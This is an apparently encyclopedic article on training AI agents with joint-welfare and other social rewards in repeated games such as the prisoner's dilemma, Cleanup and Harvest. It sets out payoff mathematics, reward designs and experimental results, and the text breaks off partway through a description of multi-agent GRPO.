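# Training agents on joint-welfare reward: cooperation in repeated games and the evidence for a changed motive

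## Repeated games, social preferences and three explanations of cooperation

A joint-welfare reward is a training signal for an artificial agent equal to the sum or mean of all players' payoffs in a game. An individual reward, which is more common, equals only the agent's own payoff. Researchers have used joint-welfare reward to train agents in games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off when all of them do, and these agents often cooperate.

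It is harder to establish why the agents cooperate. An agent may have come to value the other player's payoff for its own sake. It may care only about its own payoff, and cooperate because the other player will then cooperate in return. Or it may have acquired a habit of picking the option with a certain name or position in the list, whatever the payoffs. All three can lead to the same behaviour in the training game, but they lead to different behaviour in other settings, such as with a partner who never cooperates or in a task where nobody can return a favour. Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, which choose a move by writing its name. Several of the tests come from experimental economics, where researchers have studied the same question in human players for decades.

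### The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
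| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating: 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who defect for this reason get 1 point each, while two who cooperate get 3 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to make their ideas accessible to an audience of psychologists.

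In this table, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Each player who cooperates therefore adds 2 points to the combined score, which ranges from 2 when both defect to 6 when both cooperate.

Repetition can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round another round follows with probability d. A player who thinks ahead counts a point in the next round as worth d points now, a point in the round after that as worth d², and so on. Economists call d the discount factor, and *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also interprets it as the probability that the interaction continues. A high d can represent either a long expected game or a patient player, because the mathematics is the same. The critical discount factor is the lowest d at which cooperating is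 in a selfish player's interest.

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that specifies which action to take after each history of play. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous through the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry in the first tournament and won it. It also won a larger second tournament, whose entrants all knew the results of the first. Grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round.

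These strategies depend on an uncertain ending. If two selfish players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Since both expect defection in that round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games of 10 rounds. They use this reasoning to treat constant defection as the rational choice when the players know the game's length.

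In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. There are no later rounds, so giving brings no strategic benefit. Economists use the game to measure generosity separately from strategy.

### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a policy, a large set of adjustable numbers that determine the probability of each available action in each situation. After the agent acts, a formula written by the developer turns the outcome into a single number, the reward. A learning algorithm then updates the policy's numbers so that actions that earned more than expected become more likely and actions that earned less become less likely. Training repeats this cycle many times.

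*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) applied the method to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google, playing the game in the table above. Each prompt contained the payoffs and both players' previous moves, under the neutral names "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting, and the model replied with one of the two names. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation updated the model after every few games, 1,000 times in total. The researchers compared several rewards, including the model's own points and the sum of both players' points.

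The discount factor has a counterpart in this training procedure. A developer can reward each move with the points from its own round only, or can also count points from later rounds at a discount. If only the move's own round counts, training gives the agent no incentive to build a partner's goodwill, however long the game lasts.

### A weight on the other player's payoff

A social preference is a stable tendency to value other players' payoffs for their own sake. The simplest way to write one down is

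u = own payoff + w × other player's payoff.

Here u is what the player tries to maximize, and the welfare weight w is how much the player values one unit of the other player's payoff relative to one unit of their own. A selfish player has w = 0, while a player with w = 1 cares only about the sum of the two payoffs. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) uses this definition to rewrite the one-round prisoner's dilemma and calls the weight a measure of pure altruism. Psychologists infer something similar, called Social Value Orientation (SVO), from people's choices between allocations of money to themselves and someone else.

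With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3w to such a player, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 4. Cooperating against a defector is worth 4w, and mutual defection is worth 1 + w. In both cases, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if w is at least 1/3. This is because a player who cooperates gives up 1 point to give the other player 3 points, each of which is worth w to the first player.

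A player's expectations about the partner are irrelevant only for special payoffs like these. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 4 to 5 and the others stay the same, a player needs a weight of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. A player with a weight of 1/2 would then exploit a cooperative partner and cooperate with one who defects. Threatening to punish defection with permanent defection also fails between two such players, because neither would want to carry out the threat. More concern for others can therefore reduce cooperation in some games. Hashidate shows that in games where a player gives up more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator, players with identical payoffs and identical, correct beliefs about how altruistic people are may settle into full cooperation or into none. The amount of cooperation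 is therefore a poor measure of w even in a one-shot game.

### Why patience and altruism can produce the same play

Return to the original payoffs, and take a player with weight w and discount factor d who faces a tit-for-tat partner. If the player cooperates in this round, the player loses 1 point and the partner gains 3, which changes u by 3w − 1. In the next round the partner copies the move. The partner then loses 1 and the player gains 3, a change of 3 − w, which counts at d because it comes a round later. No other round is affected, since the player's next move is a separate decision. Cooperation pays if

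(3w − 1) + d(3 − w) ≥ 0,

which is the same as

d ≥ (1 − 3w) / (3 − w).

For a selfish player, with w = 0, cooperation requires d to be at least 1/3. Comparing total payoffs over the whole game gives the same threshold, since always cooperating earns 3/(1 − d), always defecting earns 4 + d/(1 − d), and the two are equal at d = 1/3. At w = 1/3 the right-hand side falls to zero, and the player cooperates even with no interest in the future. Between w = 0 and w = 1/3, a higher w lowers the d needed for cooperation.

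| Welfare weight w | Lowest d at which cooperation with tit-for-tat pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 or more | 0 |

A player with w = 0.2 and d = 0.2 cooperates, although neither value would be enough alone. More important for interpreting training results, a patient egoist (w = 0, d = 0.9) and an impatient altruist (w = 0.5, d = 0) both cooperate with tit-for-tat in every round. The egoist's discounted gain from each act of cooperation is 1.7 and the altruist's is 0.5, but an observer who sees only the moves cannot detect this difference, even over a thousand rounds.

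The result does not depend much on the exact form of the preference. In *Patience or Fairness?*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012) studied inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, instead of a weight on the other's payoff. They found that it acts as a "substitute" for patience because it sustains cooperation at lower discount factors. Some of the cooperation observed in experiments could therefore come from patience alone or from patience combined with fairness. A similar trade-off exists in evolutionary biology. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013) modelled populations in which individuals tend to meet their own kind and have some chance of knowing a partner's past behaviour. Either factor can support cooperation once it exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, and a little of one greatly reduces how much of the other is needed. Their formula differs from the one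 above because relatedness enters it as a chance of meeting a similar individual, not as concern for a partner.

Experiments with people show how hard it is to tell whether cooperation comes from self-interest or from concern for the partner. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) compared how 278 people, most of them students around Boston, played a repeated game with how much they gave away in a later $6 dictator game. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8 units, depending on the group. Another round followed with probability 7/8, and the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Generosity in the dictator game went with cooperation only in the group where cooperating gave the partner the least. In that group, the errors left constant defection as the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither player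 could gain by departing alone. (Without errors, a 7/8 chance of another round would have been high enough to support cooperation.) In the other groups, where self-interest could support cooperation, generous and selfish people cooperated about equally often. If anything, the selfish ones were slightly less likely to defect throughout.

Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to maximise their own long-term payoff, and a large majority of their participants said this motive mattered more than helping the partner. *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Backhaus and Breitmoser, reaches a different view from 12 experiments on the same game. It finds that players look only a limited way ahead, and that the values they appear to place on situations in the game are compatible with inequity aversion. The first study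 has more direct evidence on altruism because it measured altruism separately, with a dictator game. But giving in that game is an imperfect measure, sensitive to how the experimenter sets up the choice, and with only a few dozen people per group, the lack of a correlation does not rule out a modest effect.

### Three explanations of increased cooperation

Suppose an agent cooperates more after training than before. One explanation is that its preferences have changed, meaning that training has raised its w. The agent would then cooperate because doing so benefits the other player, even if it expected nothing in return.

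A second explanation is that the agent's strategy has changed. Its w may still be zero, but its rule of play or its expectations are different. It may now take account of later rounds, expect partners to reciprocate, or play tit-for-tat where it used to defect. Such a change does not require training. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. The simplest account is that the added sentence changed how GPT-4 interpreted the defection.

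The third explanation is cue-following, where the agent chooses an option because of its label, position or wording, whatever its payoffs. An agent whose training always attached cooperation to "action1" may have learned only to write "action1". Researchers have focused on this possibility less with human players, who normally understand that a label is arbitrary. It is a constant concern with language models because they respond to wording in everything they do. Akata and colleagues named the options F and J to avoid associations with the words "cooperate" and "defect", and they checked that GPT-4's unforgiving play persisted when they reordered and relabelled the options.

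More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agent. It might have a small positive w and also a better grasp of reciprocity, or it might have a preference that operates only when the prompt looks like a game. Evidence for one explanation therefore seldom rules out the others.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions when the payoffs, the partner, the horizon or the task changes. The table gives these predictions for three simple agents, all of which cooperate with tit-for-tat in the original game. The altruist has w = 0.5 and d = 0, the egoist has w = 0 and d = 0.9, and the cue-follower picks whichever option carries the label that meant "cooperate" in training. Each agent understands the situation it is in.

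| Change | Impatient altruist | Patient egoist | Cue-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels swap places, payoffs stay with the actions | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Cooperating still costs 1 and the partner still returns it, but it gives the partner nothing | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The partner always cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| The partner always defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
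| The round is known to be the last | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Dictator game in which each point given up becomes 3 for the recipient | Gives | Keeps everything | Depends on the labels |

Changing the payoffs is a good way to detect cue-following, because the altruist and the egoist both respond to payoffs and the cue-follower does not. It is less good at separating the altruist from the egoist. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. The impatient altruist cooperates if w is at least c/b, and the selfish player facing tit-for-tat cooperates if d is at least c/b, so raising c will eventually stop both. To separate them, an experimenter has to change what the partner receives while leaving the agent's own payoffs alone, as in the second row of the table, because the egoist has no reason to react to that change.

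Changing the partner distinguishes the egoist from the other two. The altruist goes on cooperating with a partner who always defects, and gets 0 points a round instead of 1 while the partner gets 4 instead of 1. An agent's exploitability is how much a selfish partner can gain at its expense. But the prediction depends on what the agent believes about the partner. An egoist who mistakes an unconditional cooperator for a tit-for-tat player will also cooperate, and so look like an altruist. To control for these beliefs, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told human participants that their opponents were robots playing grim trigger. They varied the chance of another round, so that cooperating was sometimes in a selfish player's interest and sometimes not. Participants who cooperated when it was not in their selfish interest showed a bias towards cooperation that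 beliefs about the opponent could not explain.

When the last round is known, an egoist facing a mechanical tit-for-tat partner should cooperate until that round and then defect. An agent with w = 0.2 will also defect there, because with these payoffs a weight below 1/3 is not enough to sustain cooperation when no rounds remain. A last-round test can therefore miss a real but moderate social preference. Cooperation in the earlier rounds of a fixed-length game may not show a social preference either. In a model of such games, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013), in *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, found that a player who does not care about fairness will cooperate at first to pass for one who does.

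In the standard dictator game, each unit given up becomes one unit for the recipient, so a player with the utility function above gives nothing unless w is at least 1, which means caring about the recipient at least as much as about oneself. An agent with w = 0.5 would therefore look selfish. If each unit given up becomes three for the recipient, the threshold falls to 1/3, the same as in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Many people do give in the standard version, which suggests that the linear formula leaves out part of human generosity, such as a preference for equal shares.

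### The training reward and what the agent pursues

A developer who trains an agent on joint-welfare reward knows that the reward measures the total payoff. That knowledge doesn't establish that the trained agent wants a high total payoff. The reward shapes the agent's policy during training, but the agent runs without it afterwards. An observer therefore has to infer what the agent pursues, if anything, from its behaviour or from the internal workings of the network.

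In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the total payoff by 2 points whatever the partner does. An agent that computes the total and maximises it will cooperate every time, and so will an agent that always writes "action1". Both get the same joint-welfare reward in every round of training, so the updates have no basis for favouring one over the other. The patient egoist does equally well with a tit-for-tat partner, since the two players together earn 6 points a round. Which of these policies the agent learns depends on its starting point and on which one the learning algorithm reinforces most easily. Cooperation also doesn't show which reward the agent was trained on, because an individual reward can produce it too if the partner reciprocates and the update gives enough weight to later rounds.

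The wording of the training prompt adds another ambiguity. Tennant and colleagues asked the model which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points", but the summed reward depended on both players' points. A model that learned to cooperate might have learned to read the question as being about the joint score, or it might equally have learned to ignore it.

Tennant and colleagues wanted to avoid goal misgeneralisation, a related problem in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations. They argued that training on human ratings leaves a model's values implicit, and that a reward written down in advance would be more transparent. Such a reward does make the developer's intention explicit, but their own model, after training on the summed payoffs, kept cooperating in a game where the larger total required defecting.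 They suggested that it had learned a bias towards cooperation regardless of the goal behind the reward, because cooperation had always been the best choice in training, or that it could not take the other player's previous move into account. Both explanations are conjectures about one small model, and neither would mean that it had a preference for joint welfare.

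## How a joint-welfare reward is built

A developer can include other players' payoffs in an agent's reward in several ways, and these don't all favour the same behaviour. In the formulas below, R is the agent's training reward, r is its own payoff, r′ is the other player's payoff, and n is the number of players. The examples use the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 3.

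### Sums, weights and averages

The plain sum is R = r + r′, with one term per player in larger groups. Cooperating always adds 2 points to this total, so it is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does.

The weighted sum is R = r + w × r′, where r is the agent's own payoff, r′ is the other's, and w is the welfare weight. Cooperation is dominant when w exceeds 1/3, the threshold from the previous section. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, write the same reward with weight a on the agent's own payoff and 1 − a on the other's, so cooperation is dominant when a is below 3/4.

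The group mean is the plain sum divided by n, so it ranks all policies exactly as the sum does. The division matters only if the training procedure also contains terms of a fixed size, such as a bonus for trying varied actions, because those terms carry more weight relative to the smaller reward.

### Penalties for unequal payoffs

Other rewards respond to how the payoffs compare. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for human players and used it as a training reward. For two players it is

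R = r − α × max(r′ − r, 0) − β × max(r − r′, 0).

The first penalty applies when the agent's reward is lower than the other player's, and the second when it is higher. With more than two players, each penalty is an average over the other players. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 4 points minus a penalty of 4β, so cooperating with a cooperator is better if β is above 1/4. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 − 4α and defecting yields 1, so defecting is better whatever the values of α and β. Inequity aversion can therefore support mutual cooperation, but mutual defection also remains stable.

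McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward from Social Value Orientation. They turn the ratio of the others' average payoff to the agent's own payoff into an angle. At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° the shares are equal, and at 90° the others have everything. The developer chooses a target angle, and the reward is

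R = r − k × |target angle − actual angle|,

where k sets the size of the penalty. The angle depends only on the ratio, so mutual defection at 1 point each satisfies a 45° target as well as mutual cooperation at 3 points each. Only the agent's own payoff makes the second outcome more rewarding.

The table gives the agent's training reward for each outcome. The inequity-aversion row uses α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the SVO rows use k = 0.05 per degree.

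| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent defects, other cooperates | Agent cooperates, other defects | Both defect | Cooperating is better against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Nobody |
| Plain sum | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Everyone |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | Everyone |
| Group mean | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Everyone |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 | Cooperators |
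| SVO, target 45° | 3 | 1.75 | −2.25 | 1 | Cooperators |
| SVO, target 90° | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.25 | Everyone |

With a 90° target and k above 1/15, an agent gets a higher reward when its partner exploits it than when both cooperate. If every agent has this reward, each gets the most reward when another agent takes the points.

A later version of the SVO reward, used in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), avoids this oddity. The reward is the agent's own payoff times the cosine of the target angle, plus the others' average payoff times the sine of that angle. This is a weighted sum with w equal to the tangent of the angle. An angle of 45° gives w = 1, and cooperation becomes dominant in the example game at about 18°.

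### Why the added term changes the best policy

Developers also add terms to a reward simply to speed up learning. An agent in a maze may receive a small bonus for every step towards the exit, because it would otherwise wander for a long time before earning anything. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, an arbitrary bonus can change which policy is optimal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that cannot, now known as potential-based reward shaping. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to the next state s′ adds

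dΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where d is the discount factor.

Over a whole game, most terms in these bonuses cancel. The first move adds dΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds dΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is discounted by d because it comes a step later, so it contributes d²Φ(s₂) − dΦ(s₁). The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the matching terms at each later step. If the potential is bounded and the game never ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general formula, in which each policy's value falls by the average potential of the starting states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem's converse, that among bonuses that depend only on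 the move, no other form preserves the optimal policies in every environment, apart from a rescaling of the original reward.

The partner's payoff does not cancel in this way. If the partner always cooperates and the discount factor is 0.9, the weighted partner term gives an agent that always cooperates an extra 3w points each round, for a discounted total of 30w over the game. An agent that always defects gets nothing extra. With a large enough w, always cooperating therefore scores higher than always defecting.

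A developer could turn the partner's payoff into a potential by setting Φ to what the partner earned in the last round. The agent would then receive d times the partner's payoff now and lose the full payoff one round later. Discounted to the present, that loss equals the gain, so helping the partner would bring no net reward. A joint-welfare reward works only because it falls outside Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that potential-based rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

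### Adding reward and transferring it

The total reward in training can exceed what the game pays. Under the plain sum, two cooperating agents receive 6 points each, 12 in all, although the game gives them 6 between them. The developer has supplied the rest. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that such rewards rely on an innate disposition in the agents, which self-interested agents would have no reason to adopt. They study a real transfer instead, in which players sign a binding contract to keep a share s of their payoffs and divide the remainder equally among the others. For two players, each ends up with

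s × r + (1 − s) × r′.

Their first example is the same prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players give away 1/4. A player who cooperates still lowers their own payoff by 1 but now bears only 3/4 of that loss, and receives a quarter of the partner's gain of 3, which is also 3/4. The player breaks even whatever the partner does. If both give away more than 1/4, cooperation is strictly dominant. At 30 per cent, the final payoffs are:

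| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.0, 3.0 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| Defect | 2.8, 1.2 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The contract must bind both players. If only one gives away 1/4, that player loses 3/4 by cooperating and gets nothing back. The recipient loses 1 by cooperating and gets back only 3/4, so neither player has a reason to cooperate.

Larger groups need larger transfers. Willis and colleagues consider three players, where each cooperator's 3 points are split between the other two, and find that the players can keep at most 3/5 of their own reward. The same calculation gives 1/4 for ten players. But if each player's cooperation benefits just one other player, and each player directs transfers to the one whose help they need, everyone can keep 3/4 even in a group of three.

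Players under such a contract can be entirely selfish. They cooperate because it raises their own payoffs, and would stop if the contract lapsed. When two players split everything equally, each receives half the total, which is the group mean. A learning algorithm given this number as a reward makes the same updates whether it comes from a selfish player's share under a contract or from a term that a developer added to make the agent care about its partner. The formula alone therefore does not determine whether training has produced an altruist in the original game or an egoist in a game with shared payoffs.

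### Noisy rewards and lazy agents

When an agent's reward includes other agents' payoffs, it also reflects the effects of everything those agents do. The learning algorithm then has to work out how much of a good result came from the agent's own action, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Hughes and colleagues rejected the group's total payoff as a training reward partly for this reason, and warned that the problem grows with the number of agents.

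In the example game, noise is a much weaker objection to the summed reward with two players than in large groups. Suppose every other player cooperates or defects at random with equal probability, and each cooperator's 3 points are spread evenly over the others. Under the plain sum, an agent's own cooperation adds 2 points, while the others' choices vary the total with a standard deviation of √(n − 1) for n players. That is 1 point with two players and 3 points with ten, which is more than the agent's own effect. Under individual reward, the agent's own cooperation lowers its reward by 1 point, while the standard deviation from the others' choices is 1.5 points with two players and 0.5 with ten. The summed reward is therefore the clearer signal in the two-player dilemma but the noisier one with ten players.

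Shared rewards can also produce lazy agents, which leave the work to others. When one agent has already learned a useful job, a second agent that tries to learn it is clumsy at first and stops whatever it was doing before. If the group's reward drops as a result, training makes further attempts less likely. This problem requires a task in which one agent's work can replace another's, so it cannot happen in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where each act of cooperation adds 2 points regardless of what anyone else does.

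### Experiments with small networks, 2018 to 2023

The early experiments trained small neural networks from scratch, without language. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer developed one of the first prosocial rewards and used it in Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates but worse than defecting if the partner doesn't. Willis and colleagues report that the reward helped agents settle on the better of the two stable outcomes. Stag Hunt is easier than the prisoner's dilemma because even a selfish player wants to cooperate with a cooperator.

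Hughes and colleagues moved to two five-agent video games, which later researchers reused. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and never return to an area that agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Each episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps.

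Payoffs in these games arrive at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running averages of recent payoffs instead of single rewards. Agents with individual reward failed in both games. In Cleanup, the guilt penalty led groups of five to a solution in which two agents did most of the cleaning. This worked only when nearly all the agents had the penalty, because free riders could exploit the guilty ones. The envy penalty did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents who took too many, though the fines caused large losses.

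When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. They interpret this as evidence that the penalties helped with credit assignment, by penalising agents immediately for actions that did their damage much later. If so, the reward changed behaviour partly by making a long-term consequence easier to learn, which could help a selfish agent too.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, with five agents playing at a time. In some populations, all agents had the same SVO target, while in others the targets varied. The table shows the average collective return and an equality score, where 1 means all agents earned the same.

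| Population | Return, Harvest version | Equality | Return, Cleanup | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° populations did little better than the selfish ones. A reward for equal shares gives agents little reason to produce anything to share. The altruistic populations earned much more, but most of their members worked while a few collected the apples, as expected if every agent aims for the others to have everything. Mixed populations avoided much of this inequality. The comparison favors the altruists, because McKee and colleagues chose the penalty size k that maximized the earnings of all-altruist populations, but the altruists still did clearly worse than the mixed populations in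 Cleanup.

Madhushani and colleagues returned to the prisoner's dilemma, set in a small world where agents, before they meet, collect green resources to cooperate or red ones to defect. They trained agents with target angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. These agents learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of their partner. A selfish agent trained against them learned to defect against everyone, since unconditional cooperators do not punish defection. The choice of angles may partly explain why the first agents ignored what their partner did. In this version of the game, an agent that exploits a cooperator scores 5, which gives the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4 from the previous section. The two high angles correspond to weights of 1.7 and 3.7, far above both thresholds, and the two low angles correspond to weights below both. Under all four rewards, an agent therefore had no reason,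 within a single meeting, to treat cooperators and defectors differently.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues tried to get the productivity of an altruistic reward without the division into workers and free riders. Their reward is

R = (a × r^ρ + (1 − a) × r′^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ = 1, the formula is the weighted sum of the two payoffs. As ρ falls, the lower payoff counts for more, so unequal outcomes lose value. The Cleanup experiments used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, chosen after a search, and applied the formula to total payoffs over future steps instead of single payoffs.

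Applying the fairness part directly to the example game turns a reward for unconditional cooperation into one for cooperating only with cooperators. With a = 0.3 and ρ = 1, cooperating against a defector is worth 2.8 and defecting is worth 1. Lowering ρ to 0.2 reduces the value of cooperating to 0.67, because one player gets nothing, while defecting is still worth 1.

In the Cleanup experiment, two agents played with a cleaning tool that failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 training runs with the combined reward, in 2 of 10 with inequity aversion, and in none with the group mean or individual reward. With the group mean, one agent always cleaned while the other free-rode. Those pairs cleaned almost as much as pairs with the combined reward but collected about 42 per cent less. When the tool was fully reliable, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the combined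 reward and in none with the group mean.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the combined reward puts 70 per cent of the weight on the partner, while the group mean puts only 50. Wei and colleagues also varied the parts separately. Lowering ρ at a fixed a = 0.3 barely affected the amount of cleaning but divided the work more evenly. Raising the weight on the partner increased cleaning, but at the extreme both work and apples were divided very unequally. The two parts of the formula therefore seem to have different effects, at least in a game with two agents.

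### Unequal players

A penalty for unequal payoffs is based on the assumption that a gap reflects how the players behaved. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the players start from different positions. Two prisoners face a prisoner's dilemma, but an earlier conviction adds 5 years to any sentence the second one receives. If both cooperate, the first serves 1 year and the second serves 6. If the second defects while the first cooperates, the first serves 3 years and the second serves 5, so the gap narrows from 5 years to 2.

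For the second prisoner, who is already worse off, defecting saves 1 year and shrinks the gap between the two sentences from 5 years to 2. An envy penalty of α = 1 adds that 3-year reduction to the gain from defecting, which rises from 1 to 4, even though the reward is meant to promote cooperation.

Demir and colleagues found similar effects in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where half the agents earned 1.5 points per apple and half earned 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. Under the SVO reward, they had a beam that removes an agent for 25 steps, and they used it mainly on the high earners because this narrowed the gap between them.

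Their remedy rescales each payoff to the range between the lowest and highest payoffs that the agent itself has received. In the prisoners' example, mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both, and the gap disappears. They combined this rescaling with agent-specific weights and with estimates of others' payoffs that each agent makes from what it can see. The resulting agents learned to cooperate faster and no longer singled out the high earners, though the main comparisons test the changes together.

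The plain sum handles the extra 5 years better, because adding a constant to one player's payoff doesn't change how much either action contributes to the sum. But it is biased toward agents who get more points per apple. If two agents want the same apple, the sum is always higher when the one who gets 1.5 points takes it. Rescaling the payoffs before adding them would remove that bias, but the result would no longer measure total payoff.

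### A guilt penalty scaled from human data

Researchers usually choose the size of a social term by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, estimated it from an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. They measured guilt as how much worse people felt about a partner's bad outcome when they, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They then used the estimate, 1.118, as the weight on a penalty that an agent receives if it chooses the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's average.

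| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 1.118 | 0.46 |
| Human participants | 0.48 |

The close match is weak evidence that the method works. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with several times the estimated amount. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each version only once.

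The penalty also encourages different choices than joint welfare would, because it penalizes the agent for a partner's bad luck but gives no credit for good luck. The average penalty for a typical lottery in the simulation is about 8 points, so the agent should refuse many lotteries that would leave both players better off on average. Agents with no guilt penalty had the highest welfare score, 22.7 against 18.4, although part of that gap may be the penalty itself, because the score sums the agents' returns.

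### Calling the reward a preference

Most of these researchers describe the reward term as a preference of the agent. McKee and colleagues write of "social preferences", Wei and colleagues of "altruistic preferences", and Hughes and colleagues of "guilty" agents. This vocabulary comes from theories of human choice. McKee and colleagues, for example, draw on interdependence theory, a social psychology theory that people mentally convert the payoffs of a game into values of their own and act on those values.

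For a trained agent, the developer's code converts the game's payoffs into a joint-welfare reward, and it does so only during training. Calling the joint-welfare term the agent's preference assumes that the network has learned to make the same conversion. McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher social value orientation (SVO) targets cleaned more and left more endangered apples alone, but they measured this in the same games and among the same agents as in training. Madhushani and colleagues' results don't establish that the network learned the conversion either. Green resources stood for cooperation throughout their prisoner's dilemma, so their measurements could not rule out that the agents were just following the color.

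## What training on joint reward produces in repeated games

Unlike the small networks in the early experiments, which learned each game only from its rewards, a language model starts with habits from human text and often cooperates before any training on the game. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained such models to play repeated games in three ways: on each agent's own payoff, on the sum of both agents' payoffs, and with a method called Advantage Alignment. This method still aims at the agent's own payoff, but it is a form of opponent shaping, in which training accounts for how the agent's actions change what its partner does or learns.

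The agents trained on joint reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other but lost heavily to selfish partners. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other less reliably, but selfish partners gained little from them.

### The update for an agent's own payoff

For individual reward, Piche and colleagues used multi-agent GRPO, a version of group relative policy optimisation, which is a common algorithm for training language models. The model plays ten-round games against itself, and the algorithm then updates it as follows:

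1. It groups together games that started from the same random seed. Chance events, such as how much each player values an item, are the same across the group, so differences in score come from what the players did.
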